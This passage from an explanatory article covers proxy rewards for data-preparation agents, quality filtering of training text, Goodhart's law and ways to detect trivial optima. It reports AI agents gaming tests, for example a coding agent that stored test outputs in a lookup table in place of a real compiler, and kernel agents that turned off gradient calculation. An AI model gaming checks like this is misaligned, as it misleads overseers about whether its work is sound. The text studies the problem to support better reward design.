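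Newer systems try to predict which repairs will improve the model. Comet, the system in *Step-by-Step Data Cleaning Recommendations* (2025), adds errors to a column and records how far accuracy falls. Suppose accuracy is 0.80 with 10% errors, 0.78 with 20% and 0.76 with 30%. Extending that line back to zero errors predicts an accuracy of 0.82, so cleaning the column should gain about two percentage points. Comet compares this estimated gain with the effort of cleaning and recommends which column to clean next. *DMCO* alternates between cleaning and model search within a single computing budget, so time spent on repairs reduces the time left to find a better model.

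### Quality filters for training text

Developers of language models face a similar problem with web text. They usually score documents for quality and train on those with the highest scores. Common filters reject pages with repetitive text or too few ordinary English words. Other filters use a classifier trained to recognise documents that resemble a trusted collection.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the value of such filters depends on model size and training length. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, making repeated passes over the text, and measured how well each model predicted three other collections of text.

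The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six versions when computing power was limited, but the best when there was enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters looked unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of the five filtered versions. The documents and their quality scores didn't change, so the scores went from a good guide to a bad one purely because the models and training runs grew.

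Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words shuffled, and with enough training the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to appear together. They suggest that a large model can process bad text separately from good text, while a small one has to compromise between them, and they prove a version of this for a much simpler, linear model.

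For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that models trained on unfiltered text would overtake those trained on the output of one standard filter at around 10³⁰ training operations. This is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so they still expect filtering to matter when computing power is limited. The projection extends far beyond their experiments, which used at most 10 billion tokens.

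Repeated factual errors in training data are expected to harm models at any scale. For example, a model trained repeatedly on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong answer. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, likewise links factual errors in training text to false statements by models, though it also cites evidence that models can tolerate low or moderate noise in worked reasoning. In a table, the closest equivalent to a factual error is a wrong label, which structural rewards ignore.

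Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) judged filtering more favourably in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that a classifier had selected for its resemblance to a trusted collection. Stricter filtering usually improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough filtered text to avoid repeating any of it, so a strict filter did not leave them short of training data. Mohri and colleagues had a small, fixed supply and trained until more training on it brought little improvement. Filtering is more attractive when text is plentiful and computing power is scarce.

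Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the score works for a different reason than its name suggests. Stricter filtering often made models worse at predicting the trusted collection itself. An ideal classifier's score is

share in the trusted collection / (share in the trusted collection + share on the web).

Suppose news stories make up 2% of the trusted collection and 2% of the web, while worked physics answers make up 1% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. News stories then score 0.5 and physics answers score 0.91, so the filter prefers the physics answers even though news stories are twice as common in the trusted collection. The filter mainly removes text that is typical of the web.

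In a further experiment, the researchers used one filter to build a trusted collection large enough to train on, then used that collection to guide a second, stricter filter. Training on the trusted collection gave 50.1% accuracy, while training on the second filter's output gave 53.8%. If text were useful because it resembled the trusted collection, training on the collection itself should have given the higher accuracy. The researchers conclude that the score mainly selects text that suits common benchmarks, so the gains may not extend to other uses.

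*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) gave the first clear evidence that filtering too strictly can hurt model performance. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on filtered web text, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents but always keeping 40 gigabytes for training. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. A shortage of data can't explain the fall, because every model had the same amount of training text.

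Gao suspected that the classifier favoured text like its trusted collection, web pages shared on Reddit. To test this, he measured how much of the remaining text resembled books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter had discarded about 60% of the documents, then dropped sharply, even though books are usually well written. Nait Saada and colleagues saw a similar fall in accuracy with only one of their trusted collections, a set of mathematical web pages. They think this collection led the filter to select text that was too specialised. How much text a filter can discard without harming performance therefore depends on the trusted collection and the task.

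*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filtering improved performance on nearly all tasks, despite leaving less text for training. But the quality scores were a poor guide to where filtering would help. Performance improved most on questions about academic and biomedical subjects, although text from those fields had ranked among the lowest in quality, and it fell on questions about books, which had ranked among the highest.

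One response is to choose the trusted collection by how much it improves a model trained on it. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a small language model, assumes that text which improves a model during training will also be a good example for the quality classifier. The classifier is still fast enough to score huge amounts of text, but its examples of quality are chosen by downstream performance. A data-preparation system could similarly fit the weights of a structural reward to performance measured on earlier datasets.

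### When faithful data is the goal

A distorted column is a serious fault when people use the data to learn about a population instead of to predict individual cases. In van Buuren's simulation, filling missing values with conditional means cut the share of values above the true 90th percentile from 10% to 5.4%. A health agency estimating how many people have dangerously high blood pressure would miss almost half of them. The filled column's estimated effect on another variable rose from 0.33 to 0.57, which would make a weak relationship look much stronger. A classifier trained on the same column might still be as accurate as before.

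Random draws correct these biases, but using a single set of draws still means treating guesses as measurements. Analysts therefore often create several versions of the table with different draws and use the variation between the results to judge how uncertain those results are. For this purpose, each version must preserve the distribution of the true data, not that of the dirty table.

Records about individuals need different treatment again. Filling in patient E's missing pulse with a random draw may keep the hospital's distribution of pulses right, but nobody measured that value, and a doctor might act on it. It is safest to leave the gap visible, which a completeness score penalises. Retaining records, however, becomes almost a goal in itself. Deleting patient F's record because of the pulse of 700 might improve a classifier, but the hospital would lose a real patient's data over a typing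 error that someone could correct from the original chart.

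## Why does maximising a proxy so often end in a trivial action?

A reward that never uses the labels selects the same pipeline for every task on the same table. If two tasks need different pipelines, that choice must be wrong for at least one of them. Suppose doctors order a heart scan only for patients with chest pain, and arthritis depends only on age. A missing scan then predicts that a patient has no heart disease, but it is irrelevant to arthritis.

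| Patient | Age | Scan result | Heart disease? | Arthritis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (training) | 30 | 5 | yes | no |
| H (training) | 70 | missing | no | yes |
| J (new) | 35 | missing | no | no |
| K (new) | 65 | 5 | yes | yes |

The downstream model gives each new patient the labels of the most similar training patient, with ages scaled so that 30 becomes 0 and 70 becomes 1. One pipeline fills the missing results with the mean, which leaves every patient with a result of 5. Only age then affects which patients are most similar, so J gets G's labels and K gets H's. The model predicts arthritis correctly for both patients but gets heart disease wrong for both.

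Another pipeline replaces the result with a flag, 1 for scanned and 0 for not scanned. J is now 0.875 from H and about 1.01 from G, so J gets H's labels and, by symmetry, K gets G's. The model predicts heart disease correctly for both J and K but gets arthritis wrong for both.

Both pipelines fill every cell and keep every row, so both score 1 under R1 (completeness and retention). The search selects the same pipeline for both tasks, and either choice gets two of the four predictions right. Choosing a pipeline for each task would get all four right. Adding the class balance, which L2C-TFM's agent observes, would not help, because each task has one "yes" and one "no" in the training data.

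This argument explains why a label-free reward can favour a bad pipeline, but not why it would favour the same pipeline on every table. That also requires a fixed action that always maximises the reward, as any imputer does for R1 and the no-op does for R6 (low distortion). No fixed action always maximises a reward for guessing deliberately hidden cells, so that reward could favour different imputers for different tables, though they could still be the wrong ones for some tasks.

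Label-free rewards can be useful when the designer knows how a table's structure relates to the tasks. If a sensor writes −999 whenever it fails, removing those codes helps with almost any prediction, and a program can count them without labels. A designer can also choose the pipeline that should do best on average, so filling the gaps is a sensible default if nine in ten of the hospital's tasks resemble the arthritis task.

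A model's confidence is a less reliable substitute for labels. On imbalanced datasets with label noise, Berti-Equille selected the pipeline that made TabPFN v2 most confident and got a macro-F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.65 when selecting by macro-F1 on labelled validation rows and about 0.61 without cleaning. Selecting by confidence was therefore no better than not cleaning, even though TabPFN v2 still used the training labels as context.

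### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes causal, extremal, regressional and adversarial mechanisms.

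Causal Goodhart best describes R1 (completeness and retention). In raw data, completeness is a reasonable sign of quality because careful collection leaves fewer gaps and fewer errors. Imputation raises completeness without making the collection more careful. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't help the students learn.

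Extremal Goodhart fits R6 (low distortion) better. It occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking the damage. Among pipelines that repair the same faults, the one with less distortion may well be more careful. But the pipeline with the least distortion repairs nothing, so low distortion stops indicating careful repair exactly where the reward is highest.

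Regressional Goodhart is a different failure, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so high scores are partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A pipeline that scores 2 then has an expected true value of 1. The score is too high, but the top-scoring pipeline still has the highest expected true value. Lucky validation scores are a problem of this kind, which does not produce trivial actions.

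Chance errors in the proxy do more harm when huge errors are fairly common. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. This is unlikely to matter for accuracy on held-out rows, because accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the proxy. For example, a contractor paid for each filled cell might fill them with zeros. R1 and R6 collapse to a trivial action even without such a person, because simply enumerating the pipelines finds the same optimum.

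### What the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where several things have value, resources are limited, and a proxy counts only some of the valuable things. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise the optimiser could give up a little of something omitted, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and score higher.

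One example is a recommendation system with four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no good can fall below zero, maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

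R6 (low distortion) fits this pattern quite well. It does not measure repair, and most repairs lower the reward by changing the table's distributions, so the reward is highest when nothing is repaired.

The theorem depends on a trade-off, so it applies less well to R1 (completeness and retention), where both terms can reach 1 without making the filled values any worse. R1 therefore leaves the quality of the filled values arbitrary instead of driving it to its minimum. A time penalty would create the trade-off. If finding a true value in paper charts takes ten minutes and writing a zero takes none, any penalty per minute makes zeros score higher than correct values.

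Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm. Roughly, every change must eventually become impossible or unacceptably bad if it continues, and the goods the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The condition is too weak to guarantee harm when the omitted goods can't fall very far. In Neth's example, value is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and neither x nor y can go below zero. Starting from x = y = 2, maximising x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

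Both objections apply to data preparation. Accuracy cannot fall below 0, so the theorem about unlimited harm does not cover it. The no-op that maximises R6 also loses at most the improvement that cleaning would have brought, though an arbitrary filling that maximises R1 can make the model worse than before.

Neth's alternative assumes that in the best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. For R6, this means that the best pipeline makes at least some repairs. The assumption is false when TabPFN v2 predicts just as well from the dirty table, and in that case the no-op does no harm.

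### Hackable rewards and trivial rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks two available policies in the opposite order from the true goal. R1 (completeness and retention) is hackable on the ionosphere dataset. With 15% of cells missing, R1 is about 0.85 without cleaning and 1 after mean imputation followed by standardisation. But in Berti-Equille's results, TabPFN v2's average accuracy was 0.947 without cleaning and 0.729 with that pipeline.

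Mean imputation with min-max scaling matched no cleaning, at an accuracy of 0.947. The other imputation pipeline was 22 points less accurate, a surprisingly large drop given that TabPFN v2 rescales its inputs anyway. R1 still gives both pipelines a score of 1.

Whether a reward is hackable depends on which policies are available. If the agent could choose only among the three imputers, R1 would give each a score of 1 and so could never rank two of them in the wrong order. R1 would then be a trivial reward that is unhackable by the definition but useless for choosing an imputer.

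A hackable reward need not lead to a bad choice either. Suppose three pipelines have true accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and proxy scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Accuracy and proxy score rank the pipelines in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable if the agent must pick one pipeline. It becomes hackable if the agent can choose at random. Picking the worst pipeline 60% of the time and the best 40% gives an expected accuracy of 0.78 and an expected proxy score of 0.42. Always picking the middle one gives 0.80 and 0.2, so the first policy has the higher proxy score but the lower accuracy. A search for the highest proxy score would still find the best pipeline.

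Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include every small random variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks the policies exactly as the true goal does. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as a proof that almost no proxy is unhackable. That summary does not apply to a search through 112 fixed pipelines, because a finite set of policies can allow other unhackable proxies.

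### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has seemed to work. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) describe such a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a reference policy, such as current practice. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

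Suppose an office leaves the gaps in 50% of its tables, fills them with the true values in 49% and fills them with zeros in 1%. Completeness correlates with good predictions in this office because staff who fill gaps nearly always look up the true values. An optimiser that maximises completeness could still fill the gaps in every table with zeros.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with the known correlation. They prove that a policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

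r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

Here p is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and χ² measures how far the policy's choices depart from the reference policy's. For a single decision where the policy always takes the same action, χ² = 1/q − 1, where q is how often the reference policy takes that action. The table applies the formula to the office with r = 0.8.

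| Action taken every time | Share in current practice | p | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the true values | 49% | 1 | 1.04 | +0.68 |
| Write zeros | 1% | 1 | 99 | −5.1 |

The two actions give the same completeness, but only looking up the values is sure to improve on current practice. If the office had never written zeros, χ² would be infinite and there would be no lower limit on the harm.

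This theory explains how R1 (completeness and retention) can look sensible until a system optimises it, but the theory applies only if R1 varies under the reference policy. If every table already goes through an imputer and keeps all its rows, R1 is always 1 and cannot correlate with anything.

When the correlation is weak, the formula favours keeping the current mixture. At r = 0.1, for example, the guaranteed change from always looking up the values is −0.10. Favouring the current mixture resembles R6 (low distortion), except that the reference is usual practice rather than the dirty table, and usual practice may include a lot of cleaning. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results in five environments than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which subtracts a similar penalty from one fixed proxy.

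Maximising a partly correct proxy often improves true performance at first and harms it later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that draw n answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality can switch between rising and falling at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, stopping at the right n avoids the decline.

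Stopping early does not help with R1, because a shorter search just returns a more random pipeline. At least 15 of the 112 basic pipelines score 1, the maximum, so ten random draws have at least a 76% chance of including one of them, and twenty have at least a 94% chance. Once the search has found one, searching longer cannot raise the score, and the choice among the pipelines that score 1 remains arbitrary.

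### Programs that pass tests by doing less

Software that repairs other software produced an early example of trivial optima. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi et al., 2015) examined three systems that searched for changes that would make a faulty program pass its tests. Most of the reported patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test checks what it should produce, removing the feature is enough to pass.

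Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It found at least as many correct patches as each of the three earlier systems, so their more elaborate searches had achieved little more than deletion could.

SpecBench measures whether AI coding agents exploit their tests in a similar way. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, without adding requirements.

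One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Storing answers would work on any task where the agent can see the test inputs and obtain the right outputs, so it is close to a trivial optimum.

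Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent is able to get the combinations right but lacks the signal to do so, and can backfire when the combinations are hard.

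Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a development suite of over 900 valid programs that was separate from SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs, which it accepted when it should have reported an error. The development suite had no invalid programs, so rejecting them earned no credit, just as R1 (completeness and retention) gives no credit for filling a cell with the right value.

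### Penalties that make inaction optimal

R6 (low distortion) has a close parallel in research on side effects. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so some of them penalise any change from a baseline:

total reward = task reward − λ × change from the baseline.

If λ is large enough, the agent does best by doing nothing. R4 (accuracy with a strong drift penalty) has this problem. Filling the missing 15% of cells adds 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the reward through the quality term. If it also causes a drift of 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, and accuracy has to rise by five points to make up the difference. In Berti-Equille's comparison, the agent selected the no-op under R4 on seven of the ten datasets. R6 has no task reward at all, so nothing offsets its penalty for change.

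In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) examined the choice of baseline for measuring side effects. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may prevent changes it did not cause, such as a person eating a meal. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work, for example by earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting the vase back to break. They propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

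None of these baselines would stop the no-op from maximising R6. A table does not change by itself, so inaction leaves it in its starting state, and doing nothing at any step causes no change. The replies about baselines address interference and undoing, which are different problems.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2020) suggests a more useful penalty, based on changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals instead of changes in the state itself. For a table, one could measure how well a model predicts each column from the others before and after cleaning. Min-max scaling would then incur almost no penalty, although R6 penalises it heavily. The no-op would still incur no penalty, so the agent would still need a task reward to give it a reason to act.

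Inaction can also be the right answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent might destroy any amount of what the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. But if the agent can keep everything the proxy omits unchanged, gains in a well-chosen proxy are real gains. Penalising side effects therefore makes sense as a limit on how an agent pursues a goal, but it cannot replace the goal.

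### Speedups that disappear in real training

A GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, can run faster on its own without speeding up the whole training run. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents optimise 43 kernels for speed in isolation, then inserted them into full training runs. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster alone but training was no faster or failed.

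This happened in 73.8% of the optimisations. The gap between the share of tasks with isolated gains and the share with real gains also grew with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some agents used shortcuts such as turning off gradient calculation, which training needs to update the model. This trick is close to a trivial optimum because it could speed up many different kernels when the isolated test doesn't check gradients.

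The 73.8% figure probably overstates how often agents exploited the test. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens the run by only 1%, and measurement noise could hide such a small gain. A useful but minor improvement could then count as reward hacking. The figure is a better measure of how often a kernel's speed in isolation fails to predict training speed.

Asking agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking had inconsistent effects. Reviewing after a randomly chosen 15% of steps lowered the reward hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, and reviewing after each new best score lowered it to 59.1%. Reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower the rate, so the benefit at 15% may be partly due to chance.

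*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the kernel test with agents that another AI agent had rewritten over eight days. The system kept a rewrite only if it improved results on hidden evaluations of other tasks. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The test used 38 combinations of kernel and training run, so the difference between the final agent and the human-developed one is only about three cases.

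Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent's instructions include a reminder that a hidden test will score its solutions, but a similar warning had little effect in *BAITBENCH*. Selecting agents by hidden results may have mattered more, since an agent that relied on shortcuts would have done worse.

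## How can a designer find a trivial optimum before deployment?

A designer can expose many trivial optima in seconds by scoring a few deliberately bad pipelines, so it makes sense to start with the fastest checks. Subtler faults show up only when the designer compares the reward with held-out performance. The table gives approximate computing times for the 112 basic pipelines on ten datasets of 1,000 rows. It uses L2C-TFM's timings per pipeline (0.02 seconds for drift, 0.08 for random-forest accuracy and 20 for TabPFN v2 accuracy) and excludes the time needed to run the pipelines.

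| Check | What it finds | What it can miss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score no-op, constant filling and mass deletion | Useless actions that reach the top score | Useless actions nobody thought of | Seconds |
| Count ties at the top | Rewards that can't separate good repairs from bad | A single bad winner | 20 seconds for a structural reward |
| Compare the winners across datasets | One fixed pipeline that always wins | Bad choices that vary | None beyond the scoring |
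| Shuffle the labels | Choices that ignore the task | Rewards that use the labels badly | 90 seconds (forest) or 6 hours (TabPFN v2) per shuffle |
| Correlate reward with held-out performance | Rewards that rank pipelines wrongly | One exploit among many sound pipelines | The same, per split |
| Have an agent maximise the reward | Exploits outside the list | Exploits that take longer to find | 3 to 8 hours to train one L2C-TFM agent |

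Berti-Equille looked for saturated scores and for winners that stay the same across datasets. Published work on other kinds of reward used rank correlations and agents told to maximise a reward. The suggestions to score extreme pipelines and shuffle labels follow from the formulas for R1 (completeness and retention) and R6 (low distortion), and from the heart-scan example.

### Extreme pipelines, ties and repeated winners

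L2C-TFM's basic operations include neither constant filling nor deliberate mass deletion, so a designer would have to add them by hand. Two scores are then enough to show that R1 and R6 reward trivial actions. Filling every gap with zeros earns 1 under R1, and the no-op earns 1 under R6.

Testing mass deletion can also reveal crashes. While training agents on the two smallest datasets, Berti-Equille found that outlier removal could delete every row, which left TabPFN v2 with no data and produced invalid numbers in the agent's policy. The fix was a rule that prevents outlier removal from leaving fewer than 10 rows. Ten rows are enough to run the model, but too few to make its accuracy meaningful. If only 10 easy cases remained from a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, R2 (accuracy only) could reach 1, while R7 (TabPFN v2 accuracy with squared retention) could reach only 0.65, compared with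 about 0.92 for a no-op with 89% accuracy and 15% of cells missing.

The next step is to count the pipelines that share the top score. Under R1, at least 15 of the 112 pipelines do. But a high top score is not a fault in itself. Berti-Equille reports a mean of 0.98 for R3 (accuracy, retention and quality) but does not class it as collapsed, because its high scores coincided with high accuracy.

That 0.98 is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. R2 is random-forest accuracy alone, with a reported mean of 0.72. If both figures are the rewards of the best pipelines, R3 should average at most 0.50 × 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.86. A designer could catch a mismatch like this in minutes by recomputing a few rewards by hand.

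R3 also selected KNN imputation on nine of the ten datasets. This could be the right choice each time, but the weights would favour imputation anyway. Before the drift penalty, filling the missing 15% of cells adds 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the reward, as much as a six-point gain in accuracy. To tell which explanation is right, a designer can build three test tables that need different repairs: one with no faults, one with extra zeros, and one where the pattern of missing values reveals the diagnosis. Selecting the same action for all three would suggest that the weights are driving the choice.

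A reward that selects different pipelines from another reward isn't necessarily good. R3 and R7 selected the same pipeline in only 31% of the combinations of dataset and random seed, yet their average accuracies differed by 0.0006.

### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels among the rows destroys the real relationship between the inputs and the outcome. A structural reward must still select the same pipeline as it did before the shuffle. With a mixed reward, shuffling makes accuracy roughly equal for every pipeline, so the structural terms determine which one is selected. If the same pipeline wins with real and shuffled labels on most datasets, the accuracy term probably has little influence.

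The test needs several shuffles because the winner can change by chance on a small validation set. It also can't show that a reward uses labels well, since a reward for low accuracy would respond to the shuffle too.

Shuffling the labels before preparation can also reveal whether KNN imputation is leaking them. If it is, accuracy can stay above chance even with random labels. This test would miss duplicates across the split, because each copy gets its own random label.

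### Comparing the whole ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. They use Kendall's tau-b, which takes every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings agree on the order:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the reward and the person's ranking, Q is the number in opposite orders, X is the number tied only in the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal. For data preparation, a ranking by held-out accuracy can replace the person's ranking.

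The table applies this to five invented pipelines. The saturating reward is R1, and the discriminating one is accuracy on fixed validation rows.

| Pipeline | Held-out accuracy | Saturating reward | Discriminating reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN imputation | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Mean imputation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| No-op | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| KNN imputation, then outlier removal | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
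| Zeros in every gap | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Five pipelines make ten pairs. The saturating reward ranks four pairs correctly and three incorrectly, and ties the other three, so τ = 1/√(7 × 10) = 0.12. The discriminating reward ranks nine correctly and one incorrectly, so τ = 0.80.

A designer who compares only the winning pipelines could reach the opposite conclusion. If the program lists KNN imputation first, the saturating reward selects the best pipeline, with an accuracy of 0.85, while the discriminating reward selects mean imputation, at 0.82. But if the program lists zero imputation first, the saturating reward selects the worst pipeline.

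The correlation can also be high when the top-ranked pipeline is bad. Suppose a reward ranks 112 pipelines correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 111 of the 6,216 pairs are in the wrong order, so τ is 0.96. A designer should therefore also report how much less accurate the top-ranked pipeline is than the best one. If every pipeline gets the same reward, τ is undefined (0/0), which should count as a failure.

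Small differences in accuracy make the ranking of pipelines noisy. In Berti-Equille's comparison, accuracy averaged 0.841 with no cleaning and 0.843 with the best strategy, so much of the order among good pipelines could be luck. Averaging over several splits of the data helps, as does treating pipelines as tied when their accuracies are too close to tell apart.

Measuring held-out performance for every pipeline is a worthwhile check when the designer does it once on benchmark datasets and then scores pipelines for many new tables with a reward that takes less compute. How well the ranking of pipelines carries over to those tables is uncertain.

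Muslimani and colleagues tested their measure with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. With access to the measure, they were 41% more likely to choose a reward that trained a good agent. But *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) found that two rewards trained much worse agents than two others, despite having better rank agreement. So a good ranking is not enough when an agent has to learn from the reward, though this matters less for a search that scores every pipeline.

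### Agents told to maximise the reward

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested code-writing agents on ten tabular prediction tasks. The study ran 7,000 episodes with eight language models under 15 regimes, which set how the agent may work and what feedback it gets. The agent never sees the validation or test labels. The evaluator reruns the agent's final pipeline on raw rows and scores it once on hidden test data.

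During the work, the agent's reward is

0.55 × performance + 0.15 × plan coverage + 0.30 × code checks,

minus penalties that can remove at most 60% of the sum. Target leakage or tampering with the data sets the reward for that step to zero. The end result is a separate quality score, (score − baseline) / (oracle − baseline), where the baseline is a trivial solution and the oracle a reference solution. A run without a valid final score counts as zero.

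Under ordinary instructions, the best regime had an average reward of 0.600 and an end quality of 0.754. The table shows how both changed under altered instructions.

| Instructions | Change in reward | Change in end quality |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward, with the criteria hidden | +0.003 | −0.050 |
| Maximise the reward, with the names of the criteria disclosed | +0.014 | −0.039 |
| Treat the reward as the only goal and do not solve the task | −0.027 | −0.083 |

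The first two comparisons used 480 pairs of runs each, and the third used 120 pairs with two of the models. In the first two, the reward barely moved while quality fell by 5% to 7%, so a designer who watched only the reward would have missed the drop in quality. In the third, agents that tried to earn reward without solving the task earned less of it, so they did not find a trivial optimum. In a wider comparison, though, 10 of 40 combinations of model and task showed some reward advantage that the checks had not caught.

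Within each task, the rank correlation between final reward and end quality averaged 0.296 and was positive on nine of the ten tasks. Pooling all the tasks made it slightly negative. This can happen even when the reward ranks pipelines perfectly within each task. Suppose two pipelines on an easy dataset have accuracies of 0.95 and 0.96 and rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, while two on a hard dataset have accuracies of 0.70 and 0.71 and rewards of 0.8 and 0.9. The reward orders each pair correctly, but the rank correlation (τ) across all four pipelines is −0.33. A designer should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each dataset.

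Tsymbalov and colleagues also plotted the average reward of each regime against the quality of its completed runs and found a rank correlation of 0.75. If incomplete runs count as zero, their published averages for the seven main regimes give a rank correlation (τ) of only 0.05. The regime with the highest reward, 0.647, had the lowest end quality, 0.527, because many of its runs ended without a valid submission.

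The researchers tried 15 sets of weights, including one that rewarded only performance and one that rewarded only code checks. In new runs with one model and five tasks, average quality ranged from 0.496 to 0.550, and none of the alternatives differed significantly from the default's 0.521. With 120 runs per set, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few hundredths.

Recalculating the rewards of 3,360 existing runs was more informative. With the final step left out, the rewards correlated only weakly with end quality. The average correlation was 0.239 for performance only, 0.176 for the default weights and 0.050 for code checks only.

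Training an agent to maximise a reward is a stronger test than telling it to do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on scores from a larger one and deliberately added a bonus for a feature such as self-praise. They logged the score with and without the bonus. They marked the start of reward hacking as the point where both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

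Reward hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478, so a 60-step trial would have missed all six. A designer of a preparation agent could likewise log held-out accuracy alongside the reward throughout training. L2C-TFM's agents usually settled within 3,000 steps, and running TabPFN v2 every 250 steps to measure that accuracy would add only about four minutes to a training run of several hours.

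### Distances between reward functions

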